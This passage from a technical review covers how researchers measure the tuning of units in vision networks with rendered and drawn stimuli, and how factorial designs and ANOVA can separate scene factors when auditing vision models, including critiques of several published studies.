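Pospisil and colleagues use a related measure for changes of position. They add up the covariances between the responses at every pair of positions, then divide by the sum of the products of the corresponding standard deviations. This gives more weight to positions where the unit responds strongly. Suppose responses at two central positions have standard deviations of 10 and a correlation of 0.9, and responses at a third position, near the edge of the unit's field, have a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with the others. The plain average of the three correlations is 0.3. The weighted measure is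 90 / (100 + 10 + 10), or 0.75, which better describes a unit whose preferences hold wherever it responds strongly.

### Turning objects in early networks

Tripp applied most of these measures in 2016 to two early convolutional classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-16, and compared them with neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the monkey's object-recognition system. Tripp recorded the last three layers of each network as the bent wire, the scooter and the head turned. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show what single-unit curves for rendered objects look like.

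Most of the monkey neurons had one fairly narrow peak for the wire shape. A minority responded strongly to two views half a turn apart, and very few responded equally to all views. The network units mostly had broad curves with several peaks. Some units in the third-last layer of AlexNet did have narrow peaks, but these peaks came in pairs. Tripp suggests that this may be because AlexNet's training included mirrored copies of images. Unfamiliarity with wire shapes can't fully explain the broad curves, because the curves for the scooter, which belongs to a class the networks had learned, were also broad with several peaks. The units matched monkey cells more closely for the head. Some responded most to the front view and others to both profiles about equally, and face-responsive cells in monkeys show the same two patterns.

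The plots show the first ten units in each layer whose peak exceeded 2, after smoothing over three neighbouring points. These examples don't establish what share of units had several peaks.

Size tuning was more similar between AlexNet and monkey neurons. Tripp scaled pictures of a banana, a shoe and a car, and took the 200 units that responded most to each. For each unit, he measured the half-height width, the range of sizes over which the response stayed at or above half its peak. The most common width was about 1 octave (a twofold range of sizes) in AlexNet and about 1.5 octaves (nearly threefold) in the monkey neurons. The widest in AlexNet was 4.6 octaves, and the monkey study reported widths of up to 4. Shape preferences changed more with size in the networks than in the monkey neuron Tripp used for comparison, but that was a single example neuron from an older study.

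### Drawn curves and flat outlines

Liv Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* describes the network's curve detectors as probably its best characterised neurons. In the main study of them, Cammarata and colleagues examined ten in layer 3b. They wrote a program that draws a curve with any orientation and radius, and plotted each neuron's activation against both. The drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average over ordinary images. Each neuron responded most at one orientation and less as the curve turned away from it, but responded to a wide range of radii. Changing the colour or brightness made little difference.

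A neuron that responded to any line at the right angle could produce some of these results, so Cammarata and colleagues also drew corners made of two straight lines. The neurons responded when one of the lines followed the direction of the preferred curve, and responded most when the corner as a whole came closest to that curve. Peak activation rose as the researchers rounded the corner into an arc. This is good evidence that the neurons respond to curvature as well as to the direction of a line.

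The plots also contained thin streaks, where a barely visible change in orientation or radius shifted the activation by several standard deviations. A sweep with one image per level could land on such a streak and show a peak or dip that would disappear if the image were slightly different. Rendering a few slightly different images around each level and averaging their activations guards against this.

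*Curve Circuits* (2021) used the same drawings to check its account of how the neurons in InceptionV1 work. It set the weights of a small network by hand to follow that account, and found that the hand-built neurons responded much like the real ones across radii and orientations.

Pospisil and colleagues tested far more units, with stimuli borrowed from research on V4, an area of the monkey brain that supplies the inferotemporal cortex. The set has 51 flat shapes at up to eight rotations, 362 images in all, which the researchers showed in white on black to 22,096 units of AlexNet. Many V4 neurons respond to a particular degree of curvature at a particular place on an object's outline, such as a sharp point at the upper left. A standard model expresses this as

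*R* = *k* × max over *j* of [ exp(−(*c*ⱼ − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) × exp(−(*a*ⱼ − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²) ],

where *c*ⱼ is the curvature at point *j* of the outline, *a*ⱼ is the angle of that point around the shape's centre, μ_c and μ_a are the preferred values, σ_c and σ_a set how quickly the response falls away from them, and *k* is a scaling constant. One unit in the second layer, for example, preferred a sharp point at 135 degrees, with σ_a = 23 degrees. An equally sharp point at 112 degrees would get exp(−1/2), or 61%, of the full response.

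For that unit, the model's predictions correlated with the actual activations at 0.78, compared with about 0.8 for the best V4 neuron. The fits depended on what the network had learned. With random weights, only about 14% of units had correlations above 0.5, and none matched the best units of the trained network. When Pospisil and colleagues shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes and refitted the model, the correlation stayed below 0.07 for 99% of units, so the model wasn't flexible enough to fit just any set of responses.

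The same second-layer unit shows why one curve at one position isn't enough. When the researchers moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, the unit's overall response was still 87% of its maximum, but it preferred different shapes, and the correlation with its responses at the centre was close to zero. Preferences varied less with position in deeper layers, and only the last four of the network's eight layers had typical consistency near or above that of V4 neurons.

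### Solid objects, rendered and real

Flat outlines can't show whether a unit responds to the solid form of an object. Srinath, Emonds and colleagues (2021), in *Early Emergence of Solid Shape Coding in Natural and Deep Network Vision*, rendered branching 3D shapes in four ways: with a matte surface, with a polished surface, and as flat bright and flat dark silhouettes. An evolutionary search found shapes that each unit responded to. They then calculated a preference for solid shapes,

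SP = (*S* − *P*) / max(*S*, *P*),

where *S* is the summed response to the solid versions, matte or polished, whichever was higher, and *P* is the summed response to the flat versions, bright or dark, again whichever was higher. With *S* = 10 and *P* = 5, SP is 0.5.

Of 143 neurons in area V4 of awake monkeys, 94 had a preference value above zero, meaning they responded more strongly to solid shapes than to flat ones. Researchers had for decades studied V4 mostly in terms of flat patterns. In the third layer of AlexNet, 376 units averaged 0.15. A unit with that value responds 85% as strongly to flat shapes as to solid ones, so the typical preference was small.

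Shading adds gradual changes of brightness inside the outline, and a unit that responds to such gradients would also score above zero. Srinath and colleagues ran controls for this in the monkey neurons. In 11 neurons that preferred solid shapes, the average preference stayed positive (0.26) across a range of contrasts. It also stayed positive (0.21) in 11 neurons tested with random-dot stereograms, where the solid form is visible only through differences between the two eyes' images. When the shapes looked like glass or chrome, 20 of 25 neurons still responded more to their best shape than to their worst. The AlexNet result is based on the matte, polished and flat renderings, so brightness gradients remain a possible explanation of it. An experimenter could test this by painting a gradient of similar strength onto the flat silhouettes.

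Real objects can also be filmed as they turn, though with less control. *The Toybox Dataset of Egocentric Visual Object Transformations* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes videos recorded by people who wore cameras built into glasses and turned household objects and toys by hand at a roughly constant speed. The dataset has 12 categories of 30 objects each. Each rotation clip shows two full turns in about 20 seconds, so the time in the clip gives the approximate angle.

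Wang and colleagues ran a clip of a turning mug through the classifier Inception v3 and recorded the 2,048 neurons of its last hidden layer. The mug turned twice in the clip, and its handle stuck out to one side twice per turn, or four times in total. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into regular oscillations, to measure how strongly each neuron's activation rose and fell at that rate. Some neurons were active when the handle was visible at the side, and others when it was in front of or behind the mug. Some stayed active throughout, and some never responded. A neuron that responds only when the handle points to the right peaks once per turn, so sorting neurons by this measure could rank it low even though it is clearly tuned to yaw.

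They then set neurons to zero, starting with those that oscillated most, and measured the classifier's scores on ImageNet photographs. The score for "mug" fell much faster than when they zeroed neurons at random, while the score for "car" fell no faster. Zeroing only the top 20 or so made "mug" less probable and "cup" slightly more probable, as expected if some of those neurons help distinguish mugs from cups by the handle. Few tuning studies also test whether the tuned units affect the network's output.

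The main weakness of Toybox is that a hand always covers part of the object. The person's grip may also shift as the mug turns, so a neuron that seems to follow the handle might be responding partly to fingers. The camera also adjusted its exposure automatically. The cup clip is a partial check, because a cup without a handle looks much the same from every side, and the neurons oscillated less when it turned. A rendered mug could be turned without a hand in the image.

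### Transformer neurons and sparse-autoencoder features

Few such measurements exist for newer networks. Studies of sparse-autoencoder features still mostly describe them by the photographs that activate them. For example, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, looked for features of the image encoder DINOv2 that are active for a whole group of related ImageNet classes, and found some for whales, woodwind instruments and warships. Those results don't show whether the whale feature depends on the angle of the whale or the colour of the water. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that an explanation of a vision model must be testable by controlled experiments. The experiments from 2025 and 2026 that sweep a stimulus property for single transformer units use flat patterns,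 and none rotates a rendered object or moves a light source.

The largest is that of Mohan and colleagues. They tested transformers trained in five different ways at nine depths each, and treated each sparse-autoencoder feature as a unit. They also followed ordinary neurons over the course of training. For each feature they kept the stripe width with the highest orientation index, then fitted a bell-shaped curve whose sharpness is a number κ. The half-width at half height is

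½ arccos(1 − ln 2 / κ),

so κ = 3 gives about 20 degrees. The widths mostly lay between 15 and 40 degrees, a range they describe as typical of the primary visual cortex. Orientation-selective units were commonest in the early layers, and the training method mattered more than the size of the model.

To decide whether a unit was selective, they shuffled its orientation labels many times and checked how often the shuffled curve scored as high as the real one. They gave the shuffled curves the same choice of stripe widths as the real curve, so that choosing the best width would not inflate the count of selective units. But the index does not measure the size of the effect, because the calculation first subtracts the lowest value of the curve. A curve that rises smoothly from 100 to 100.1 gets the same score as one of the same shape that rises from 0 to 10. A network has no measurement noise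 to hide such a small rise, so the first curve would also pass the shuffle test. The number of selective units may therefore include many whose orientation tuning is too weak to affect anything later in the network. The difference between the highest and lowest values of each curve would show how many.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* repeated the curve-detector test on features in the second layer of a vision transformer. Each feature responded consistently to curves at one angle, and together the features covered all angles. So features similar to InceptionV1's curve detectors also appear in a network with a very different design. The script that Galella and colleagues wrote for MAPS would let someone run the corresponding test with solid objects.

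### Turning a description into predictions

A verbal description of a unit implies a set of tuning curves, and the experimenter can write them down before rendering anything. If unit 217 responds to dog heads, its activation should stay about the same when the ground or the sun changes, and fall when something hides the head. Other descriptions imply other curves:

| Change to the scene | "dog head" | "fur texture" | "dog on grass" |
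|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles or sand replace the lawn | flat | flat | falls |
| The sun moves, with the dog still well lit | flat | nearly flat | flat |
| A plain grey coat replaces the fur | small change | falls | small change |
| The dog turns to face away | falls | nearly flat | nearly flat |
| A box hides the head | falls | nearly flat | nearly flat |

No real curve is perfectly flat, so the experimenter must decide in advance how much variation to allow. One option is to divide the range of activations across backgrounds by the drop in activation when the box hides the head. Suppose hiding the head lowers the activation from 8 to 2. If grass, tiles and sand give 8.0, 7.6 and 7.4, the ratio is 0.6 / 6, or 0.1, and the description "dog head" holds. If they give 8.0, 3.0 and 2.5, the ratio is 0.92, so the ground matters almost as much as the head and "dog head" is at best half of the description.

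Drawn stimuli have ruled out "clock" as a description of neuron 3b:379. The neuron responds very strongly to bare arcs, whereas a clock detector should respond to them weakly. "Clock" would be a natural description from photographs alone because, as Cammarata and colleagues point out, many of the photographs that most excite the neuron show clocks. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes neurons in the same network that often respond at the edges of objects. They also respond where fine detail meets a smooth area with no boundary between objects, which is evidence against describing them as object boundary detectors.

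Photographs sometimes change how a tuning curve should be interpreted. A neuron in the next layer, 4a:406, seemed to detect upward-facing curves but also responded unexpectedly at two other angles. In photographs, it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, and Cammarata and colleagues concluded that "tilted 3D circle" was a better description. Rendered images could test this further. From far away, a round rim's apparent height is its width times the sine of the camera's elevation, so the rim looks half as high as it is wide at 30 degrees and circular from directly above. If the neuron responds to tilted circles, a plain hoop at 30 degrees should excite it as much as a cup does, and both responses should fall as the camera rises overhead.

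### Silent units, poor defaults and mixed responses

Some units never respond to the stimuli. In AlexNet, 13% of the units that Pospisil and colleagues tested gave zero for all 362 shapes, and another 7% responded to only one. The researchers excluded units that responded so rarely, which was reasonable for a comparison with V4, but their results therefore describe only units that flat shapes can excite. Even among the ten units per layer that best matched V4 neurons, the best photograph produced about twice the response of the best shape in the second to fourth layers, and more than eight times the response in the last.

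*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) found a similar limit in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Some of its neurons responded selectively to particular features of simple coloured shapes, while others showed no clear preference. According to the study, the features those neurons prefer were probably rare or absent in the images.

A poor default scene can hide the tuning of a unit that responds to the object. Suppose a unit outputs max(0, *y* + *f* − 6), where *y* depends on the dog's yaw and runs from 0 in profile to 4 from the front, and *f* depends on how much fur is visible. With *f* = 1, the output is zero at every yaw. With *f* = 5, it runs from 0 to 3, a tuning depth of 1, and with *f* = 8, it runs from 2 to 6, a depth of 0.5. Yaw changes the value before the cut-off at zero by the same amount in all three cases, so recording that value would reveal the tuning even with *f* =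 1, where it runs from −5 to −1. In a real network, the factors may not simply add, and measuring how they combine requires an experiment that varies several of them together.

Tripp covered parts of black outline shapes with black squares, and the units' responses fell much more than those of monkey neurons. The responses fell less when the shapes were red and no longer merged with the squares, so part of the apparent sensitivity to occlusion came from the choice of colours.

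Sweeps can also mislead when a unit responds to several unrelated things. If unit 217 responded to both dog heads and car wheels, every sweep that began with a dog would support the label "dog head", because changing the yaw or lighting would never produce a wheel. Photographs are better for finding such units, provided that they include more than the few that activate the unit most. Gorton samples images from ten bands between zero and the highest activation, since a second kind of stimulus may appear only among the moderate responses.

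Measuring sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons can help, because the autoencoder may split a mixed neuron into simpler parts. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to curves at two very different orientations. Gorton's autoencoder divided it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. With a stronger penalty on the number of active features, the feature that responded to both orientations weakened and the other two grew stronger. A feature's tuning curve therefore depends partly on the autoencoder's training. An experimenter who finds a feature with two peaks should measure it again in a second autoencoder before attributing both peaks to the vision model.

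## Separating the effects of several factors

To find out whether a unit's tuning curve depends on the default scene, an experimenter needs images in which several factors change, and the number of images grows quickly. PUG: ImageNet has only 122 images per asset because Meta's team used a one-factor-at-a-time design, which changes each factor alone and leaves the rest at their defaults. A full factorial design combines every level of each factor with every level of the others. Combining PUG: ImageNet's backgrounds, sizes (including the default), textures, camera orientations, object orientations and lights in this way would take

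64 × 7 × 9 × 18 × 18 × 7 = 9,144,576

images per asset. At the speed of one image per second that *PUG* reports, 64 GPUs would need about 40 hours for one asset and more than three years for all 724. Even this count treats the 18 camera orientations as a single list of six yaws, six pitches and six rolls. Combining the three angles with one another, for both the camera and the object, would raise the total to about 1.3 billion images per asset.

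PUG: Animals does use a full factorial design, but with fewer factors and levels. It has 3,072 images of each animal, whereas changing one factor at a time over the same levels would take 72.

### A grid of four images

The extra images matter when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Suppose an experimenter shows a unit a dog from the side and from the front, in dim and in bright light, and records these activations:

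| | Dim light | Bright light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side view | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Front view | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Average | 2 | 6 | 4 |

If the default scene is the side view in dim light, turning the dog to the front or brightening the light alone leaves the activation at 2. The experimenter would conclude that the unit ignores both factors. If the default is the front view in bright light, turning the dog to the side or dimming the light alone lowers the activation from 10 to 2, so both factors seem to have large effects. The measurements are correct in both experiments, but each covers only three of the four images, and neither shows that the unit needs a front view and bright light together.

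With all four images, the experimenter can calculate the main effect of pose, which is the average change it causes over both levels of light. This is 6 − 2 = 4, and the main effect of light is also 4. There is also an interaction, because turning the dog to the front adds 8 in bright light and nothing in dim light. To compare the sizes of these effects, the experimenter can split each activation into the overall mean, a part due to pose, a part due to light and whatever is left over:

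| Scene | Activation | Mean | Pose | Light | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side, dim | 2 | 4 | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Front, dim | 2 | 4 | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| Side, bright | 2 | 4 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Front, bright | 10 | 4 | +2 | +2 | +2 |

The variance of the activations is the average squared distance from their mean, (4 + 4 + 4 + 36) / 4 = 12. Each of the last three columns has a variance of 4, so pose, light and their interaction each account for one third of the variance.

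Interactions like this are probably common in neural networks, because a cut-off at zero is enough to create one. Suppose that a unit's value before the cut-off is −8 for the dim side view, 0 for each of the two mixed scenes and 8 for the bright front view. Pose and light each add 8 regardless of the other, so each accounts for half the variance and there is no interaction. The cut-off replaces the negative value with zero, which makes the activations 0, 0, 0 and 8. Each is 2 less than in the earlier example, so the interaction again accounts for a third of the variance. Recording the unit's values both before and after the cut-off shows how much of an interaction comes from the cut-off alone.

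### Dividing the variance among factors

Aubry and Russell applied the same calculation to whole layers and to factors with many levels. Let θ = (θ₁, …, θ_N) be the levels of the N factors in one image, and let F(θ) be a unit's activation for that image minus its average over the whole grid. The marginal feature for factor *k* at level *t* is

F_k(*t*) = the average of F(θ) over all images with θ_k = *t*.

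The residual is the part of the activation that the marginal features do not explain:

Δ(θ) = F(θ) − Σ_k F_k(θ_k).

In the example, the marginal feature for pose is −2 for the side view and +2 for the front view, and the last column of the table lists the residual.

In a full grid, the variances of these parts add up to the total:

var(F) = Σ_k var(F_k) + var(Δ).

Squaring F = Σ F_k + Δ and averaging over the grid gives these variances plus cross terms, so the equation holds if every cross term is zero. Each level of one factor occurs equally often with each level of another, so the average of F₁ × F₂ is the average of F₁ times the average of F₂. Both averages are zero because F has a mean of zero. Over all the images with θ_k = *t*, F averages F_k(*t*), the marginal feature for *k* is also F_k(*t*), and the other marginal features average zero. The residual Δ therefore averages zero at every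 level of every factor, so its cross terms are zero too. Dividing var(F_k) by var(F) gives factor *k*'s share of the variance.

With two factors, the residual is their interaction. With three or more, it includes the interactions of every pair and every larger group of factors. An experimenter can isolate the interaction of one pair by averaging F over all images that share a particular level of each of the two factors, then subtracting the two marginal features.

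For a layer, F(θ) is a list with one entry per unit, and the variance is the sum of the units' variances. Units whose activation varies more therefore count for more. Suppose a layer consists of the unit in the example and a second unit that outputs 20 for a front view and 0 for a side view in any light. The second unit has a variance of 100, all due to pose. The layer's share for pose is (4 + 100) / (12 + 100), or 93%, although only a third of the first unit's variance is due to pose. Dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation first gives the units equal weight and lowers the layer's share for pose to 67%.

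### What the renders showed about three networks

Aubry and Russell tested AlexNet, a network of the same design trained on photographs of scenes (Places), and a network from Oxford's Visual Geometry Group (VGG). They recorded the output of each network's last convolutional stage, pool5, and of the two layers after it, fc6 and fc7. Besides chairs and cars, they rendered 701 sofas, 258 beds and 191 toilets. Each experiment varied "style", meaning which 3D model of the category appears, and one other factor. For rotation, they rendered every model at 36 angles with the camera raised 10 degrees, producing 45,396 images of chairs alone. Other experiments used 36 positions in the picture or 40 sizes, with every object seen from the front.

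The table gives each factor's share of the variance, averaged over the five categories. The "Viewpoint" share is the average across the experiments on rotation, position and size.

| Network | Layer | Viewpoint | Style | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | pool5 | 26.4% | 28.2% | 45.0% |
| AlexNet | fc6 | 19.4% | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| AlexNet | fc7 | 15.6% | 49.4% | 35.0% |
| Places | pool5 | 26.8% | 26.8% | 46.8% |
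| Places | fc7 | 17.8% | 49.4% | 32.9% |
| VGG | pool5 | 21.2% | 26.4% | 52.4% |
| VGG | fc7 | 12.3% | 56.2% | 31.5% |

In all three networks, later layers depend relatively more on which object is in the picture (style) and less on how it is placed (viewpoint). The residual also shrinks in later layers, so their responses are closer to a sum of separate style and viewpoint effects.

Viewpoint's share of the variance can fall from one layer to the next even if the variance it causes stays the same. Suppose the total variance in AlexNet's pool5 is 100, of which 26.4 is due to viewpoint. If the total rose to 169 in fc7 while the viewpoint variance stayed at 26.4, the viewpoint share would drop to 15.6%. In Aubry and Russell's test on photographs, however, matching chairs by their fc7 features recovered orientation less often than matching them by pool5 features, which suggests that some information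 about viewpoint is lost.

Aubry and Russell plotted the marginal features along the directions in which they vary most. In AlexNet's pool5, left-facing and right-facing cars lie close together, while left-facing and right-facing chairs lie far apart. In fc6, mirrored views are close together for both categories. fc6 still distinguishes front from side but has largely stopped distinguishing left from right, which a single percentage for rotation would not reveal.

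The results for colour depended on what each network had learned to classify. Between pool5 and fc7, the share for background colour rose from 24.3% to 35.1% in Places, but fell from 17.3% to 14.4% in AlexNet. Aubry and Russell suggest that colour is more informative about the type of scene than about the category of an object. Shares also depend on the stimuli. In AlexNet's fc7, the colour of a rendered object had a larger share (24.0%) than the colour of its background, each measured in an experiment that also varied style. But for a plain square on a plain background, the background colour had a share of 39.9% and the square's colour 19.2%.

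Widening a factor's range can greatly change the shares of variance, although Aubry and Russell found that sampling a factor more densely left them unchanged. Suppose that turning a dog by 20 degrees and moving the light by 20 degrees each raise a unit's activation by 2, with no interaction. In an experiment with those two changes, each factor accounts for half the variance. If the experimenter turns the dog by 40 degrees instead and the activation rises by 4, yaw accounts for 80%, though the unit is the same. A claim that a unit depends more on yaw than on light should therefore state the range of each factor.

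### Testing only part of the grid

A fractional factorial design uses a chosen part of the full grid. It usually gives each factor two levels, written −1 and +1. Suppose an experimenter wants to add the ground as a third factor to the test of pose and light. The full grid has eight images, but the experimenter can render only four by always setting the ground to the product of the other two signs:

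| Pose | Light | Ground (pose × light) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (side) | −1 (dim) | +1 (grass) | 2 |
| +1 (front) | −1 (dim) | −1 (tiles) | 2 |
| −1 (side) | +1 (bright) | −1 (tiles) | 2 |
| +1 (front) | +1 (bright) | +1 (grass) | 10 |

Each level of each factor appears in two of the four images, and no two factors are correlated. The activations come from the unit that needs a front view and bright light. The ground has no effect on this unit, yet its average activation is 6 on grass and 2 on tiles, an apparent main effect of 4. The four images can't separate the effect of the ground from the interaction of pose and light, because both have the same pattern of signs. Statisticians call this aliasing or confounding.

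*Process Improvement*, part of a statistics handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes an example with eight measurements for three factors, then estimates the main effects from four of them. The first factor's effect is 8 in this half and 8.5 in the full set. The second factor's effect is 16 in the half but only 1.5 in the full set. The handbook states that the other four measurements would lead to similar estimates, but they give −13 for the second factor. The two halves disagree because the first and third factors interact strongly, which raises the second factor's estimate in one half and lowers it in the other.

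### Eight images for five factors

*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) proposes using such designs to audit vision models. The experimenter renders a planned set of images, measures the model's error on each, and tests which scene factors the error depends on, then generates extra training images aimed at the problems found. Sarkar's example of the first step tests five factors in eight images. Sarkar describes it as a Resolution IV design, which would keep main effects separate from interactions between pairs of factors.

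The plan doesn't have that property. It sets three factors, A, B and C, to all eight combinations of −1 and +1, then sets D = AB and E = AC. Multiplying a column of signs by itself gives a column of +1s, so D = AB makes the product ABD equal to +1 in every image. Likewise, ACE is always +1, and so is the product of the two, BCDE. The resolution of a design is the number of letters in its shortest such product, which here is three.

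NIST lists five factors in eight runs as Resolution III because every main effect shares its pattern with at least one two-factor interaction. *Tables of 2^(k-p) Fractional Factorial Designs* gives the same two rules for D and E and, for the same reason, lists no "clear" effects. Different rules wouldn't help, because eight images allow only seven mutually uncorrelated columns of signs, and a Resolution IV design would need nine, five for the main effects and four for the interactions of A with B, C, D and E. With 16 images, five factors fit into a Resolution V design, which separates all main effects and two-factor interactions, though three-factor interactions could still distort them.

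This error matters for Sarkar's first experiment, which uses the dSprites factors of shape, scale, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. If A to E stand for the factors in that order, the interaction of shape and horizontal position is AD, which has the same pattern of signs as B, scale. The experiment plants this interaction as its bias, so in an eight-image audit the bias would appear as an effect of scale. The actual audits used balanced sets of 5,000 and 400 images, so this confusion does not affect their results, but they also don't show how well a fractional design would work.

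### Analysis of variance and its F values

The audits use one-way analysis of variance, or ANOVA, which tests one factor at a time by grouping the images according to its levels. For each factor it calculates

F = (variation between the group averages) / (variation within the groups),

with each variation divided by its degrees of freedom. That number is *g* − 1 for the top and *n* − *g* for the bottom, where *g* is the number of groups and *n* the number of images. Sarkar applies this to the loss, the number that measures how wrong the model's output is for an image, but the same calculation works for a unit's activation.

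In the four-image grid, the side views average 2 and the front views average 6. The variation between the two groups is 2 × (2 − 4)² + 2 × (6 − 4)² = 16, with one degree of freedom. The variation within the groups is (2 − 6)² + (10 − 6)² = 32 for the front views and zero for the side views, with 4 − 2 = 2 degrees of freedom. F is therefore (16 / 1) / (32 / 2) = 1. Analysts normally treat such a value as no evidence of an effect, although pose accounts for a third of the variance. One-way ANOVA counts the effects of light and of the interaction as variation within the groups, as if they were noise.

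F also grows with the number of images. If the experimenter rendered 100 different dogs in each of the four scenes and all of them produced the same activations as before, F would be 199, while pose would still account for a third of the variance. An F value shows how strong the evidence for an effect is, not how large the effect is. It can be converted into a share of the variance with

share = (*g* − 1)F / [(*g* − 1)F + *n* − *g*].

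### A planted shortcut on dSprites

In the first experiment, Sarkar trained a small convolutional network to tell squares, ellipses and hearts apart in 30,000 dSprites images with two deliberate biases. Squares appeared only on the left, ellipses in the middle and hearts on the right, so the network could learn position instead of shape. The images also covered only 5 of the 40 orientations. The network reached 100% accuracy on the biased images. The table shows its F values on 5,000 balanced images before and after correction. The shares come from the conversion formula, with each level treated as a separate group.

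| Factor | Levels | F before | Share before | F after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 3 | 219.7 | 8.1% | 8.3 | 0.3% |
| Scale | 6 | 5.8 | 0.6% | 26.3 | 2.6% |
| Orientation | 40 | 45.9 | 26.5% | 20.3 | 13.8% |
| Horizontal position | 32 | 2.1 | 1.3% | 1.0 | 0.6% |
| Vertical position | 32 | 1.5 | 0.9% | 1.5 | 0.9% |

Shape has the highest F before correction, but orientation accounts for more than three times as much of the variance in the loss as shape does. The audit clearly found the missing orientations, though its evidence for the position shortcut is much weaker. Horizontal position has an F of 2.1, which is statistically significant with so many images, but it accounts for only about 1% of the variance.

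Averaging over shapes can hide a network's reliance on position. A network that relies entirely on position might have a loss of 0 when a shape is in its usual third of the picture and 3 when it is not. In a balanced set, one in three shapes at each position is in its usual place. The average loss is therefore 2 on the left, in the middle and on the right, and 2 for squares, ellipses and hearts. Both main effects are zero, and the shortcut appears only in the interaction between shape and position.

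Before correction, the five main effects add up to about 37% of the variance. The five factors completely determine a dSprites image, so most of the remaining 63% must come from interactions. Sarkar acknowledges that one-way ANOVA captures only the average effect of each factor and that settings with many interactions may need a multi-way analysis. The planted shortcut is such a setting, and a two-way ANOVA of shape and horizontal position on the same 5,000 images would test for it directly.

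The audit also found significant effects of scale and vertical position, which were not planted. Under Sarkar's rule, any factor that is irrelevant to the task but has a significant effect is a shortcut, unless the training data lacked some of that factor's levels. Yet Sarkar labels only horizontal position as a shortcut in the results. Requiring a fixed minimum share of the variance would make the rule less sensitive to effects this small, but it might also exclude the planted shortcut.

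To correct the network, Sarkar added images with varied orientations and pairs of images that differed only in horizontal position. Accuracy on balanced test images rose from 49.9% to 79.0%. Also penalising differences between the network's internal features for the two images in a pair lowered accuracy to 75.1%. Adding randomly chosen images from the balanced set gave 82.4%, and domain randomisation, another form of random sampling, gave 85.1%. Sarkar treats these last two results as references rather than fair competitors because they draw on the full balanced distribution. But a renderer can also sample every factor evenly, so the experiment supports using the audit to diagnose problems more than to choose training images.

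### Cluttered scenes and the transfer of sensitivity

In the second experiment, a network had to assign each pixel of a computer-generated scene with three objects to one of four classes. The six factors were light direction, light intensity, background complexity, object material, camera angle and occlusion. All combinations of their levels would make 972 scenes. In the 500 training scenes, Sarkar varied only the material, with plain backgrounds, the camera at eye level and no occlusion. The audit used 400 balanced scenes.

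Background complexity had the highest F, 89.8, which corresponds to about 31% of the variance in the loss. Light intensity was next, with 10.3. Neither the material, which had varied in training, nor the camera angle had a significant effect. The audit therefore identified the most harmful of the five factors held fixed in training. Sarkar calls the dependence on the background a shortcut, but the network had never seen a cluttered background, so it could equally have failed because the scenes were unfamiliar.

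After correction with the penalty, the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes, rose from 0.948 to 0.998, where 1 is perfect. Training on the same added scenes without the penalty gave 0.9995, and training on random scenes gave 1.000. The task is too easy for these scores to show much about which images are best to add.

The F value for the background fell from 89.8 to 9.8, and that for light direction from 5.8 to 1.8. But the F value for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5, and that for light intensity from 10.3 to 97.6. In the first experiment, the F value for scale had also risen, from 5.8 to 26.3. Sarkar calls this sensitivity transfer and suggests that the penalty frees capacity that the network then uses for other irrelevant cues.

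Higher F values alone don't establish that the network became more sensitive to the other factors, because F is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them. Correction removed most of the errors due to the background, and these errors had been part of the variation within groups for every other factor. If the variation between camera angles stayed at 10 while the variation within them fell from 5 to 0.5, F would rise from 2 to 20 without any change in the camera's effect. Comparing the average loss at each camera angle before and after correction would show whether the network had become more sensitive. Comparing those averages with the ones for a network trained without the penalty would show whether the penalty was responsible.

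### Choosing a design for a given budget

The best design depends on which interactions the experimenter needs to measure and how many images they can produce. The table gives the number of images needed for one asset when every factor has two levels. The numbers for Resolution IV and V come from NIST and *Creating clear designs*, which catalogues such designs.

| Factors | One at a time | Resolution IV or higher | Resolution V or higher | Full grid |
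|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 6 | 7 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 7 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
| 8 | 9 | 16 | 64 | 256 |

SAS, a maker of statistical software, recommends Resolution V if resources allow, because it separates all main effects and interactions between pairs of factors. Otherwise it recommends Resolution IV, followed by further runs if a group of confounded interactions turns out to matter. Resolution III needs even fewer images, eight for up to seven factors, but interactions can distort its estimates of the main effects.

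Researchers developed these designs for factories and farms, where a single run can take days. Rendering is much faster. At one image per second, a full grid of eight two-level factors takes just over four minutes for one asset. For 724 assets, it takes about 51 hours on one GPU, or 48 minutes on 64. With a fast renderer, an experimenter with up to eight two-level factors can usually render the full grid. Fractional designs are more useful with slow renderers, such as 3DB with its complex environments.

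Two levels of a factor are too few to trace a tuning curve and can miss a peak between them, as can happen when measuring tuning depth. NIST notes that detecting curvature requires at least one point between the two levels, and that three-level fractional designs have much more complicated confounding patterns.

For factors with many levels, a random sample of the full grid is often simpler. If an experimenter draws 6,400 of the 9.1 million combinations in the PUG: ImageNet example, each of the 64 backgrounds appears in about 100 images, with everything else varied. If the activations for a background have a standard deviation of 3, their average is accurate to about 3 / √100, or 0.3. The same sample estimates interactions much less precisely, since each combination of a background and a camera orientation appears in only five or six images.

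Highly selective units need a different approach, because fractional designs assume that a few main effects dominate. Suppose a unit outputs 10 when five two-level factors are all at the right level and 0 otherwise. Only one of the 32 images in the full grid excites it. Each main effect then accounts for 1/31 of the variance, so the five together account for 16% and interactions for the other 84%. A plan with eight of the 32 images has a one in four chance of including the image that excites the unit. If it doesn't, every activation is zero and the unit seems unresponsive to all five factors. Many sparse-autoencoder features may be this selective, since training makes them inactive for most images.

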